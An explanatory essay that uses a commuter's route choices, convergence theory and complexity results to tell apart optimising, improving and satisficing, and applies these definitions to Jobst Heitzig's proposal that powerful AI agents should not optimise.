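# Improving without optimising: how to define bounded, non-optimal decision-making

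## The question and the terms it turns on

Optimisation is the search for the best available option by some measure, such as the shortest route or the lowest fare. Mathematicians and engineers have built a large theory of it, and much of machine learning consists of adjusting a model to get a better score. But people also take a road because it is quicker than yesterday's, or stop looking once they find a fare they can afford. Philosophers and decision theorists ask whether it is rational to decide like that, and some AI researchers ask whether a powerful machine that did so would be safer than one that optimises. Both debates need a clear account of how optimising differs from improving something or settling for a good-enough result, and the ordinary meaning of "optimise" is little help. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, takes "optimize" to mean making something as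 good as possible, but also advises people who do not fully understand what to aim for to optimise less hard, at least sometimes. That advice makes sense only if optimising comes in degrees.

The same difficulty came up in a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician and senior researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, set out his group's plans there in *My lab’s small AI safety agenda*, last updated in April 2024. For readers who like Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the post includes six "Laws of Non-Optimizing". The first law forbids an agent from ever attempting to optimise its behaviour with regard to any metric. It takes priority over all the others, including the second, which forbids causing suffering or doing other harm.

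Heitzig wants the ban because a powerful agent can cause very low welfare if it optimises an objective that is not almost perfectly aligned with welfare, and he thinks nobody can specify welfare well enough to write an objective that is. He also doubts that anyone can keep AI systems from becoming powerful, so he concludes that no powerful AI agent should optimise any objective.

In a footnote to the first law, Heitzig defines "optimize" as aiming to find "an exact or approximate, local or global maximum or minimum" of a given function. He uses "improve" for a mere gain on some metric. He adds that he has not tried to formalise the laws or define their terms precisely, and that he uses them as a rough guide to his work.

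A commenter replied that the definition looked broad enough to make an AI useless, since it seemed to apply to anything that uses mathematics to make decisions. The commenter asked whether the AI would refuse to name the cheapest flight from London to New York tomorrow. The commenter also could not see how improving differed from optimising, arguing that improving an estimate of the cheapest flight surely means looking for an approximate local minimum of cost, which the footnote counts as optimising.

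Heitzig conceded that the line was difficult to state and that he was relying partly on intuition. He worried less about a program that shows somebody the cheapest flight than about one that also books it. He would like an agent that finds a flight within the customer's limits on cost and duration, with at least the safety equipment the customer specifies. He called this satisficing, the usual term for accepting an option because it meets a set standard. In symbols, he defined improving as replacing a state s with a state s′ that scores higher on a metric r, so that r(s′) > r(s), and optimising as replacing s with a state s′ that no other state outscores, "or some approximate version of this".

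The commenter was only partly satisfied, because somebody who keeps improving until the gains run out looked to them very much like a hill climber, a program that keeps taking uphill steps and stops where every step leads down. Heitzig answered that a series of improvements can level off far below any maximum, and the commenter granted this in theory. Satisficing seemed to the commenter closer to what users want, because nobody would wait three days for a program to save them five dollars. But users would be annoyed if a program given a 500-dollar limit chose a 499-dollar flight when an equally good one cost 400 dollars. The commenter thought an AI must do some local optimisation to be useful.

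Much of this disagreement comes from terms that sound alike but mean different things. Each has an exact definition, and a small example is enough to show how they differ.

### Six routes to work

A commuter can get to work by six routes, A to F, which take 30, 34, 36, 41, 45 and 60 minutes. She usually takes E. She can also vary a route slightly by swapping one stretch of road for another. One such swap turns E into D, D into C, C into F, F into A, and A into B, and the same swaps work in reverse. No other two routes are a single swap apart, so the six form a chain:

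E (45) – D (41) – C (36) – F (60) – A (30) – B (34)

X is the set of available options. An *objective function* f gives every option x in X a number f(x), which the decision-maker uses to compare options. Here f(x) is the travel time in minutes, so lower is better. Higher is better for Heitzig's metric r, but setting r(x) = −f(x) converts between the two, and all the definitions carry over.

A *global optimum*, or simply an optimum, is an option x\* that no available option beats:

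f(x\*) ≤ f(x) for every x in X.

Route A is the optimum. The definition allows ties, so a second 30-minute route would also be an optimum. An optimum may not exist, however. At least one of six routes must have the shortest time, but an infinite set of options may have no best member. For example, there is no smallest number greater than zero.

The *neighbourhood* N(x) of an option is the set of options that count as one small change away from it. The neighbourhood of C is {D, F}. A *local optimum* is an option that nothing in its own neighbourhood beats:

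f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y in N(x).

Route A passes this test against F and B. Route C also passes, since its neighbours D and F take 41 and 60 minutes, even though C is 20% slower than A. A commuter on C who tries one swap at a time finds only slower roads, because the way from C to A leads through the worst of the six routes. D is not a local optimum, even though it is the best route within one swap of E, because its own neighbour C is faster.

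Whether a program has found a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. If the commuter may make two swaps at once, she can go straight from C to A, so C is no longer a local optimum. If every route counts as a neighbour of every other, "local optimum" and "global optimum" mean the same thing. A route with no neighbours is a local optimum by default.

An *approximate optimum* is an option whose value lies within a stated distance or ratio of the best value. There are two usual forms:

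f(x) ≤ f(x\*) + ε, or f(x) ≤ (1 + δ) · f(x\*).

With δ = 0.15, the cut-off is 34.5 minutes. Route B qualifies at 34 minutes, about 13% slower than A, but Route C does not. B is still not a local optimum, because a single swap turns it into A.

The ratio form depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose the commuter scores routes by minutes saved compared with E. Then A scores 15 and B scores 11, so B achieves only 73% of the best possible saving. The same route is within 15% of the best when she counts minutes travelled, but well outside 15% when she counts minutes saved. This matters little for travel time, because zero minutes has an obvious meaning. It matters more for a utility function, the kind of score decision theorists use to represent an agent's preferences, because it has no natural zero or unit. A claim that some policy comes "within 15% of maximum utility" has no definite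 meaning until someone fixes a zero, and neither does a claim that it comes within four units until someone fixes a unit. Global optimum, local optimum and improvement avoid this problem because they depend only on which of two options scores better.

The *baseline* b is the option in place before the decision, here route E. An *improvement* is an option that scores better than the baseline:

f(x) < f(b).

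This is Heitzig's r(s′) > r(s) with the inequality reversed. Routes A, B, C and D all improve on E. D's only merit is that it is four minutes faster than E. It is 37% slower than A, and a single swap turns it into C, which is also faster. Because the inequality is strict, another 45-minute route would not be an improvement on E.

*Satisficing* means accepting an option because it meets a set standard, without requiring that it be the best. The standard is the *aspiration level*, t, and the test is

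f(x) ≤ t.

With a limit of 40 minutes, the commuter accepts A, B or C. Heitzig's flight customer sets separate levels for price, duration and equipment, and a flight must pass all of them. The test does not determine which acceptable option to take. The commenter's 499-dollar ticket is an example, since both tickets pass the test and the rule includes no reason to prefer the cheaper one.

| Route | Minutes | Slower than A by | Improves on E | Local optimum | Within 15% of the best | Meets the 40-minute limit |
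|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 34 | 13% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | 36 | 20% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| D | 41 | 37% | yes | no | no | no |
| E | 45 | 50% | baseline | no | no | no |
| F | 60 | 100% | no | no | no | no |

### Which notions imply which

A global optimum is always a local optimum, however one draws the neighbourhoods, because no option beats it. It is also always an approximate optimum, however small the tolerance. It improves on the baseline unless the baseline is already optimal. If the commuter normally took A, for example, she could not improve at all. The optimum meets the aspiration level only if some option does. Under a 25-minute limit, every option fails, including A, so a satisficer has nothing to accept.

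None of these implications holds in reverse. C is a local optimum, B is within 15% of the best, and D is an improvement, but all three are worse than A. Being a local optimum and being near the best are also independent, since C is only the first and B is only the second. A local optimum need not even be an improvement. If the commuter's usual route were B, C would still be a local optimum but would take her two minutes longer. An approximate optimum need not be an improvement either. If her usual route were A, B would be within 15% of the best but slower than A. In the original example, every route within 15% of the best is faster than E, but only because E is so far from the best.

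Improving, satisficing and optimising therefore have different definitions, though the idea that they come to the same thing has some basis. Improvement, satisficing and approximate optimality each accept every option on the right side of a cut-off, but they set the cut-off differently. The commuter's current travel time gives a cut-off of 45 minutes, what she needs gives 40, and the best route plus 15% gives 34.5. With suitable numbers, any two of these tests can accept the same routes. For example, a 40-minute limit and a tolerance of one third above the best time both accept A, B and C. Local optimality can't be expressed as a cut-off on travel time, because it accepts C at 36 minutes and rejects B at 34.

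Two tests that accept the same routes can still be different tests, because the commuter may need to know different things to apply them. To find out whether C meets her 40-minute limit, she needs to time C. To find out whether D is an improvement, she needs to time D and E. To find out whether C is a local optimum, she needs to time C and its two neighbours. But to know that B is within 15% of the best, she has to know that no route takes less than about 29.6 minutes, which is a fact about all the routes, including those she has never driven. She needs the same kind of knowledge to call A the optimum.

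Changing the available options also affects some tests but not others. If a new tunnel added a 20-minute route one swap away from B, D would still be four minutes faster than E, C would still be a local optimum, and A, B and C would still meet the 40-minute limit. But A would no longer be the global optimum, though it would remain a local one, and B would now be 70% slower than the best route. Improvement and satisficing don't depend on what else is available. This is probably their most useful property for an argument about safety, because the extreme options that worry Heitzig have to be searched for.

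Improvement and optimisation coincide when there are only two options, and the critics' case is strongest here. Suppose the commuter considers only E and D. The rule "switch to D if it is faster, and otherwise stay on E" always returns the faster of the two, which is the global optimum of the set {D, E}. Many real decisions have this form, such as whether to take a job offer or keep one's present job. A defender of the distinction can fairly answer that D is the best of this pair but only the fourth best of six, so the commuter has optimised over the small set and merely improved over the large one. But then anyone who says that an agent "improves and does not optimise" has to specify the set of options. Heitzig's formula quantifies over states without specifying which are available, so it does not settle this.

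### Two wordings of the ban

Heitzig has defined optimising in more than one way. His footnote covers the search for a local optimum as well as a global one. The glossary in a later introduction to his project on non-maximising agents defines an optimisation algorithm as one that takes a function, calculates or approximates the location of its *global* maximum or minimum, and returns that location. This definition leaves out local optima, as does the formula in his reply to the commenter, where optimising means reaching, at least approximately, a state that no other state outscores.

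The difference between the two wordings becomes clear when we apply them to particular ways of choosing a route. Both concern what a procedure is for, so we examine how the commuter chooses rather than which road she ends up on.

She is optimising under either wording if she times all six routes and takes the fastest, or if she searches until she can prove that some route is within 15% of the best. Suppose instead that she starts from E and swaps one stretch of road whenever the swap saves time, intending to continue until no swap helps. She moves from E to D, then to C, and stops there. The footnote rules this out, because she set out to find a local minimum and found one. The glossary's definition does not clearly cover it, because she neither calculated the global minimum nor tried to estimate it, and she finished 20% above it.

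Both wordings permit two further procedures. She may switch from E to D because D is faster, and stop there. She may also take the first route she finds that meets the 40-minute limit. This is permitted even if the first route she tries is A, in which case a satisficer has found the optimum by luck.

Whether a hill climber breaks the first law therefore depends largely on which definition one uses. The commenter is right that it does under the footnote's definition, but it may not under the glossary's. This matters well beyond route planning, because a great many practical methods are local. Gradient descent, the standard technique for training neural networks, adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error, but in general it is not guaranteed to reach the lowest error possible. An agent that tuned its own behaviour in this way on some metric would plainly break the law under the footnote's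 definition. Whether it did so under the glossary's would depend on whether one regarded gradient descent as an attempt to approximate the global minimum, and people who use it would probably disagree about that.

Neither text gives a tolerance for "approximate", so a ban on approximate optimisation has no definite content. With a tolerance of 15%, the commuter's walk from E to C ends outside the approximate optima. At 20% it ends exactly on the boundary, and a procedure designed to finish there begins to look like approximate global optimisation. At 37% D qualifies, so a single modest improvement would reach an approximate optimum. At 50% the commuter can stay on E and be approximately optimal.

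The 40-minute limit and the one-third tolerance accept the same three routes, but Heitzig would permit the first and forbid the second, so naming a number would not be enough to show whether a rule is permitted. The difference is where the 40 minutes came from. If the commuter has a meeting in 40 minutes, she is satisficing. If she first worked out that the best possible time was 30 minutes and then allowed herself a third more, she had to find the optimum before she could set the limit. An observer who sees only the route she takes cannot tell which rule she used.

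Read literally, the glossary's wording concerns an approximation to the *location* of the optimum. In the example, F is a single swap away from A, as close as any route can be, yet it takes twice as long. Heitzig and his colleagues probably don't mean this kind of closeness. Elsewhere in the glossary they define a maximiser as an agent that looks for the action whose expected value is at least approximately maximal, so closeness to the optimum should be judged by value. The first law's ban covers any metric, but the later introduction rules out only maximising functions of the state of the world or of its course over time. Under this narrower ban, an agent could still maximise, for example, the randomness of its own policy, but not travel times or air fares, which are facts about the world.

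Dropping local optima from the definition partly answers the commenter's complaint about improvement, since a person can keep trading one fare for a cheaper one without searching for the cheapest of all. It does not answer the commenter's other complaint, about the flight. A program that goes through tomorrow's fares from London to New York and returns the lowest is looking for a global minimum, which is optimisation under every wording Heitzig has offered. Allowing such a program would require a reason that doesn't depend on how an optimum is defined.

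## Whether repeated improvement must end at an optimum

The commenter's comparison with a hill climber is about what happens over many steps. Even if a single improvement isn't an optimisation, an agent that improves again and again may end up where an optimiser would. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Each change replaces the current option with one that scores higher.
2. The scores have a ceiling, which they never pass.
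3. Scores that keep rising under a ceiling converge, meaning that they settle ever closer to some limit.
4. At that limit no small change can bring a further gain, so the agent has reached at least a local optimum.

Step 1 repeats the definition of improvement. Step 2 is an assumption, though often a safe one. For example, no air fare falls below zero. Step 3 is a standard theorem about sequences of numbers. Step 4 doesn't follow from the others. The limit in step 3 is the least upper bound of the scores the agent obtained, so the value of untried options doesn't affect it. But whether an option is a local optimum depends on all its neighbours, including those the agent never tried.

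### Sequences that keep improving and stop short

Heitzig's counterexample uses the metric r(s) = s and the sequence sₙ = 1 − 1/n, which gives the scores 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Every step is an improvement and the scores converge to 1, but 1 is not a local maximum of r because every neighbourhood of 1 contains larger numbers.

One might complain that this metric has no maximum at all, so of course the sequence misses it. But the same thing happens with a function that has an obvious lowest point. Kolda, Lewis and Torczon, in *Optimization by Direct Search*, a survey of search methods that work without slopes, use f(x) = x², whose minimum is 0 at x = 0. Their sequence is

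x_k = (−1)^k (1 + 2^(−k)).

Starting from x₀ = 2, the search moves to −1.5, then 1.25, then −1.125. The values of x² are 4, 2.25, 1.5625 and 1.2656, and they keep falling towards 1 but stay above it. The positions don't converge, because the search alternates between positive points approaching 1 and negative points approaching −1. From either 1 or −1, a tiny step towards zero would lower the value.

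The steps here are too long for the small gains they bring, but steps can also be too short. An example in Cartis's Oxford lecture slides, *Methods for local unconstrained optimization*, starts at 2 and moves towards zero in steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These steps add up to 1, so the search approaches x = 1 and gets no further. Heitzig's sequence has the same defect.

Kolda and colleagues concede that such examples may look contrived, and nobody would choose these steps on purpose. However, an ordinary method can produce them. Gradient descent moves against the slope by a distance proportional to its steepness, and Grasmair (2024), in *Backtracking Line Search*, applies it with a fixed multiplier of 1 to the function

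f(x) = x² − (x² − 1)²/10,

which has a local minimum at 0. From x = 1.1 the search goes to about −1.008, then to about 1.001. The value falls at every step, from 1.206 to 1.015 to 1.003, while the local minimum at zero has a value of −0.1. The search ends up bouncing between 1 and −1, where the slope is still steep.

No multiplier suits every function. Grasmair shows that gradient descent with a fixed multiplier reaches the minimum of x²/2 only if the multiplier is below 2. For 10x², it has to be below 1/10. A multiplier of 1 reaches the minimum of x²/2 in a single step but makes the search diverge on 10x².

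Choosing the best step length each time does not guarantee reaching the optimum either, if the directions are bad. Jarre and Toint (2014), in *Simple examples for the failure of Newton's method with line search*, construct a strictly convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, and a series of downhill directions. A search that goes to the exact lowest point along each direction still fails to converge to the bottom of the bowl. Each step is an exact optimisation along a line, so a series of optimisations need not optimise the whole function.

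### When the critic is right

On a finite set of options, the commenter's argument works, provided the agent keeps going until no neighbouring option is better. Each move is a strict improvement, so the agent can never return to an option it has left, and the search must end. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) uses this reasoning to show that a local optimum always exists in such problems. The commuter who goes from E to D to C is an example.

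A commuter who stops after one swap has no such guarantee. Neither does one who makes a swap only if it saves at least five minutes, because she never leaves E. But people often strengthen local search by repeating it. Johnson and colleagues describe the usual practice as starting from as many random solutions as time allows and keeping the best local optimum found. This is a search for a global optimum, even though each run makes only small improvements.

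In continuous problems, "until nothing nearby is better" isn't a usable stopping rule, because every point has infinitely many neighbours. The usual remedy is to demand more of each step. Let d be a downhill direction, α the length of the step, and ∇f(x)·d the slope of f in that direction, which is negative. The *Armijo condition*, also called sufficient decrease, is

f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + c·α·∇f(x)·d,

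where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the slope stayed the same all the way along the step, the value would drop by α times its steepness. The condition requires the actual drop to be at least a fraction c of that prediction. Cartis gives 0.1 and 0.001 as values used in practice.

The condition breaks the zigzag across x² very quickly:

| Step | Distance moved | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Actual as share of predicted |
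|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to −1.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| −1.5 to 1.25 | 2.75 | 8.25 | 0.69 | 8.3% |
| 1.25 to −1.125 | 2.375 | 5.94 | 0.30 | 5.0% |
| −1.125 to 1.0625 | 2.1875 | 4.92 | 0.14 | 2.8% |

With c = 0.1, the second step fails. With c = 0.001, the first eight steps pass and the ninth fails. The share keeps shrinking towards zero, so no choice of c lets the zigzag continue forever.

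But the sequence with steps that are too short passes the Armijo test every time, because the slope predicts the drop well over a short distance. Another rule has to exclude it, and the common choice is *backtracking*, in which the search tries the same fairly long step each time and shortens it only if the Armijo test fails. On x², starting at 2 with a trial step of length 1, the search goes to 1 and then to 0. On Heitzig's r(s) = s, it would take the full step every time, and the score would grow without limit.

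The search directions also must not come arbitrarily close to a right angle with the steepest way down, or the search can stall on a slope.

Under these rules, Grasmair proves that the steepness at the search's successive positions tends to zero, provided the function is twice continuously differentiable and the points at least as good as the starting point form a bounded set. The function has a lowest value, so the drops from step to step must shrink towards zero. The Armijo condition ties each drop to the steepness and the step length, so one of these must also shrink. If the steps became tiny while the function stayed steep, backtracking would have rejected slightly longer steps. But on a smooth function those steps must pass the test, so the steepness has to tend to zero.

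Even then the search may not have found a minimum. A point where the slope is zero in every direction is a *stationary point*, which can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Take f(x, y) = x² + (y² − 1)², whose lowest value, 0, is at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A search that starts at (1, 0) and always follows the steepest descent moves straight along the x-axis to (0, 0). The slope there is zero and the value is 1, but a small step in the y direction would lower it. Kolda and colleagues note that methods using only slopes can't in general be proved to converge to a minimiser, though in practice they reliably find local ones.

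Kolda and colleagues also analyse a method closer to what the commenter probably meant by a hill climber. *Compass search* does not use slopes. It tries steps of equal length in both directions along each axis, moves if any of them lowers the value, and halves the length if none does. It stops once the length falls below a set tolerance. The method accepts any decrease, as in Heitzig's definition of improvement, yet it has a guarantee like Grasmair's.

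The guarantee comes from the failed trial steps, because successful ones put no limit on how steep the function is. If every trial step of length Δ from a point fails, the steepness there is at most √n·M·Δ, where n is the number of variables and M limits how fast the slope can change. If the function were steeper, at least one trial would have reached a lower value. The bound tightens as the failed steps get shorter.

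The commenter was therefore describing one kind of improver, which keeps checking for better neighbours and stops only when it finds none. An agent can also improve repeatedly by making a preset number of changes, stopping when it meets a set standard, or taking steps that shrink on a schedule. But a designer who relies on this difference has to specify the step rule and the stopping rule, because the word "improve" doesn't specify either.

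### Rivals and capped scores

Heitzig added the example of two competing satisficers, each of which aims only to outscore the other. He argued that competition need not drive them to the maximum, because one can program them to win by 2^(−n) on the nth move. If the score to beat is 10, the first rival moves to 10.5, the second to 10.75 and the first to 10.875. The margins 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1, so the scores approach 11 even if scores in the thousands are available.

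This is correct, but it requires very fine control over the scores. If rewards come in whole cents, the margin drops below a cent on the seventh move, and after that a rival can only exceed it or give up. With a finite set of options, the rivals will reach the highest available score if each must win by at least one cent, can find any option that does so, and doesn't stop while one exists. Both rivals also have to follow the schedule. If one starts winning by a full point each time, the other must keep up or lose. The restraint comes from the shrinking margins, which the goal of outscoring a rival does not require.

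The commenter wondered whether a procedure that levels off like this might in practice amount to maximising a modified function, such as one with an exponential penalty for going more than one point above the starting reward. For a metric like r(s) = s this is easy to construct. Let c be the cap, and let

g(s) = s for s ≤ c, and g(s) = s − λ(e^(s−c) − 1) for s > c.

If λ is at least 1, g is highest at c, so a sequence that rises towards the cap converges to the maximum of g. With a weaker penalty, the maximum is no longer at the cap. For λ = 0.01, it lies about 4.6 points above the cap, and a maximiser of g would choose that point.

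So the commenter's suggestion holds for a suitable g, but it doesn't restore the original objection, because a maximiser of r would go as far past the cap as it could, whereas a maximiser of g with λ = 1 has no reason to pass it. If the danger lies in pursuing extreme values of r, both the capped sequence and the maximiser of g avoid it. They differ if the danger lies in searching hard for the maximum of any function, since the sequence follows a fixed schedule while the maximiser may go to great lengths to land exactly on c. Writing down g also requires already knowing the cap, so g describes the procedure without explaining how it chooses.

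### How hard the tasks are

Heitzig also claimed in this exchange that in most real cases optimising is much harder than finding some sequence of improvements. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of computing steps grows with its size. They usually count a problem as manageable if it has a *polynomial-time* algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

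The standard test case is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities and is NP-hard. The oldest local method, 2-opt, removes two connections from a tour and reconnects the pieces the other way if that makes the tour shorter. A tour of 1,000 cities has 498,500 possible swaps, which a computer can check almost instantly. The number of possible swaps grows with the square of the number of cities when each swap replaces two connections, and with the cube when it replaces three (*The Traveling Salesman Problem with non-convex polygonal neighborhoods*, 2026). With four connections it grows with the fourth power, and checking every swap becomes slow.

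Better search methods reduce the work further. *Algorithmic strategies for finding the best TSP 2-OPT move* (2024) reports experiments in which finding the best swap on a random tour took time proportional to about n^1.5 on average. On one map of 5,915 points, the fastest method needed about 59,000 evaluations, while checking every pair of connections would have taken 17.5 million. But picking the best swap is still an exact optimisation over the neighbourhood. An agent that only wants to improve its tour can take the first swap that shortens it.

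Finding one improvement takes little computation here because the neighbourhood is small. If the agent may exchange any number of connections, every tour is a neighbour of every other, so checking for an improvement means checking whether the present tour is the best. Between these extremes, the computation needed rises steadily with the number of connections exchanged. According to *Fine-Grained Complexity of k-OPT in Bounded-Degree Graphs for Solving TSP* (2019), the time needed to find an improving exchange of k connections grows at least like n raised to a power of order k/log k, assuming a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

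#### From one step to a local optimum

Local search can take a long time even when each step is quick. Johnson and colleagues defined a class of problems, PLS (polynomial-time local search), to study this. A problem belongs to the class if three tasks take only polynomial time: producing a starting solution, computing the cost of a solution, and either finding a better neighbour or showing that there is none. By definition, then, making a single improvement and recognising a local optimum are both easy, but how long it takes to find one is an open question.

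Their simplest example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The cost of a number is usually the number itself, and its only neighbour is the next one down. The search starts at the largest number and counts down by one. With n = 50, it may need more than 10¹⁵ steps to reach 0 this way, even though anyone can see immediately that 0 is a local optimum.

Johnson and colleagues then let each number stand for one way of making n statements true or false, and set its cost to 0 if that choice satisfies a given logical formula. The countdown now stops at the first number that satisfies the formula, or at 0 if none does. Predicting where it will stop is NP-hard, because anyone who knew the stopping point could easily tell whether the formula can be satisfied. Some agents therefore improve by very simple steps but stop at points that no known method can predict efficiently.

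*Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) proves that infinitely many maps have a starting tour from which every sequence of improving 2-opt swaps takes exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum, however well the program chooses its swaps. The exponentially long runs known in 1988 occurred only if the program kept choosing the worst available improvement, so it was still possible then to hope that real methods would avoid them.

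Their construction arranges the cities in layers, and a complete run through one layer forces at least two runs through the layer before it, so the work at least doubles with each layer. Earlier proofs established the property for exchanges of up to k connections only when k was larger. The smallest k covered was 704 until 2024, when the same three researchers lowered it to 5. They proved the property for 3 and 4 shortly before the new result, which covers k = 2, so it now holds for every k from 2 upwards.

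The gains in such a run may also be very small relative to the length of the tour. Heimann and colleagues note that adding the same large number to every distance leaves the gain of each swap unchanged, so the long runs remain. If that number is 100 times the largest original distance, all tours are within 1% of one another in length. An agent could then make exponentially many real improvements and end up less than 1% better off, because every tour, including the first, would already be approximately optimal.

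A small change to the stopping rule removes the problem. Suppose the agent accepts a swap only if it shortens the tour by at least 1%. Starting from a tour ten times as long as the best, it can make at most 229 such swaps, because a 230th would make the tour shorter than the shortest possible one. It stops at a tour that no single swap shortens by 1% or more, which need not be a local optimum. Whole-number scores can have a similar effect. For example, a commuter who measures travel time in whole minutes and starts at 45 can't improve it more than 45 times.

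These are worst-case results, and practice looks much better. Johnson and colleagues reported that studies of the popular local methods had always found local optima in very reasonable time. They also showed that problems in PLS are unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply NP = co-NP, which few researchers believe. But they identified some problems as *PLS-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time method for finding local optima in one of them would give such a method for the entire class, and nobody has found one. *Complexity of Local Search for Euclidean Clustering Problems* (2023) lists the travelling salesman problem with the Lin–Kernighan method, a successful heuristic, among the PLS-complete problems that researchers have since added.

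#### When even checking is hard

In some continuous problems, unlike in PLS problems, an agent can't even recognise a local optimum when it reaches one. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, study functions made only of squares, products of two variables and linear terms, over a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides). Other researchers had shown in the 1980s that testing whether a given point is a local minimum of such a function is NP-hard. That left open whether a local minimum might still be easy to find, a question included in a 1992 list of seven open problems.

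Ahmadi and Zhang show that, unless P = NP, repeated improvement can't be guaranteed to reach an optimum in polynomial time, because no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a local minimum, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant. The task is too hard even when the permitted error grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The proof converts a problem about groups of people into one about local minima. Given n people, it is NP-hard to decide whether some r of them are all strangers to one another. Ahmadi and Zhang build a quadratic function with one variable per person, where no variable may be negative. If no group of r strangers exists, the only local minimum is at the origin, where every variable is zero. If one exists, every local minimum lies on a face of the allowed region far from the origin. An algorithm that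 found a point anywhere near a local minimum would therefore also decide whether the group exists.

With two people and r = 2, the function is (x + y)²/2 if they know each other. This is never negative, so the origin is the minimum. If they are strangers, the function is x²/2 + y²/2 − 2xy. Along the line x = y = t this equals −t², so the function decreases away from the origin until it reaches the edge of the region. The slope at the origin is zero in both cases, so a search that accepts stationary points can stop there without determining which case holds. This is why the convergence theorems for gradient methods don't contradict the result.

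This supports Heitzig's claim against the view that improvement yields a local optimum with little extra computation. But the order of difficulty can also reverse. If the function is linear or a bowl-shaped quadratic, polynomial-time methods find the global minimum.

#### Beating a random baseline

Improvement can itself be hard if it has to exceed a baseline by a fixed margin. Suppose we have a long list of equations, each of which requires the sum of three variables to be odd or even. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies half the equations on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying even 51% of them, even if we know that some setting satisfies 99%.

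This result depends on the margin. If one round of coin tosses satisfies only 47% of the equations, an agent can easily do better. It can fix the variables one at a time, always keeping the value that leaves the higher expected score, which guarantees that at least half the equations are satisfied. Constraints on pairs of variables are also easier. *Approximation of non-boolean 2CSP* (2015) recounts Håstad's result that an efficient algorithm for these problems always achieves a better guaranteed ratio to the optimum than random choice does.

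With the three-variable equations, optimising is sometimes easier than improving. If some setting of the variables satisfies every equation, elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds one quickly. Once 1% of the equations conflict with the rest, no efficient method is guaranteed to beat coin flipping by even one percentage point, unless P = NP. Heitzig is right that finding some improvement is often much easier than finding an optimum. But difficulty can't distinguish improving from optimising, because it depends on the structure of the problem and on how large a gain the agent must make.

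## How route-finding programs find exact, near-best and good-enough routes

Finding the quickest route between two places is easy, although nobody knows a fast method for finding the shortest tour of a thousand cities. Programmers have written route planners that return the best route, a route within a stated ratio of the best, or any route under a limit. Comparing these programs shows how much computation each aim requires.

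### Finding the exact best route

On a small map, a main road leads from the commuter's home past six turn-offs, each of which runs straight to her work. Each of her six routes uses a different turn-off. One swap means leaving the main road one turn-off earlier or later. A second road leads from her home to a village and ends there.

| Junction | Minutes from home (g) | Minutes to work by the turn-off | Lower bound on minutes to work (h) | g + h |
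|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 6 | none | 25 | 31 |
| E | 5 | 40 | 16 | 21 |
| D | 8 | 33 | 14 | 22 |
| C | 11 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| F | 14 | 46 | 12 | 26 |
| A | 18 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| B | 24 | 10 | 8 | 32 |

*Dijkstra's algorithm* records the shortest time found so far from the start to each junction it has reached. At each step, it picks the unscanned junction with the shortest recorded time. It scans that junction by following every road out of it and recording a new time wherever it finds a faster route. Once the algorithm picks a junction, that junction's time is final, because any route it hasn't yet checked would pass through another junction that takes at least as long to reach. The program can therefore stop when it picks the destination.

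On this map, the program scans E first and finds a 45-minute way to work. After the village, it scans D and C, which lower the time to 41 and then 36 minutes. Turning off at F would take 60 minutes in all, so the best time stays at 36, but the main road continues past F to A, which lowers it to 30. B would take 34 minutes, so it doesn't improve on A. The smallest recorded time is now the 30 minutes for work, so the program stops and returns route A.

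The commuter who tried one swap at a time got stuck at C because route F is so slow. Dijkstra's algorithm gets past F because it compares partial trips, and only F's turn-off is slow. The best travel time to work it has found also falls in steps, but it continues until no unscanned junction is closer to home than work is, even if the next turn-off brings no gain.

*A\** (pronounced "A star") is a variant that uses the lower bounds in the table, h. Such a bound might be the straight-line distance to work divided by the highest speed on the map. The program scans the junction with the lowest g + h first, so it scans E, D, C, F and then A. Work then has a g + h of 30, lower than the village's 31 and B's 32, so the program stops without scanning the village or B.

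According to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), A\* would scan only junctions on shortest routes if its bounds were exact. But straight-line bounds are so weak for travel times on real roads that they save little or no work. A programmer can tighten them by assuming a lower top speed, but the program is then no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route.

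A method called ALT gets better bounds from stored travel times to a few landmarks. For example, if the quickest route to a landmark takes 50 minutes from a junction and 20 minutes from the destination, the junction must be at least 30 minutes from the destination. Otherwise, going to the landmark via the destination would take less than 50 minutes.

### Exact routes across a continent

The usual test map of Western Europe has 18 million junctions. In the comparison by Bast and colleagues, Dijkstra's algorithm scanned 9.3 million of them for an average trip and took 2.2 seconds. Other methods prepare the map in advance. *Contraction hierarchies*, which add shortcuts past less important junctions, took about five minutes to prepare. An average query then scanned 280 junctions and took 110 microseconds.

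*Hub labelling* is faster still. For every junction, the program stores the travel times to a set of hubs, chosen so that any two junctions share a hub on a quickest route between them. To answer a query, it adds the two junctions' times for each hub they share and returns the smallest sum. A query took 0.56 microseconds, but the stored data filled 18.8 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 for contraction hierarchies.

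These figures are for finding only the length of the trip, and listing the roads takes longer. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (Farhan and Koehler, 2026) reports about 33 microseconds to find a full route in Western Europe and 83 in the United States, whose map has 24 million junctions. When travel times change, the program takes 24 seconds to update its stored data for Western Europe and 28 seconds for the United States.

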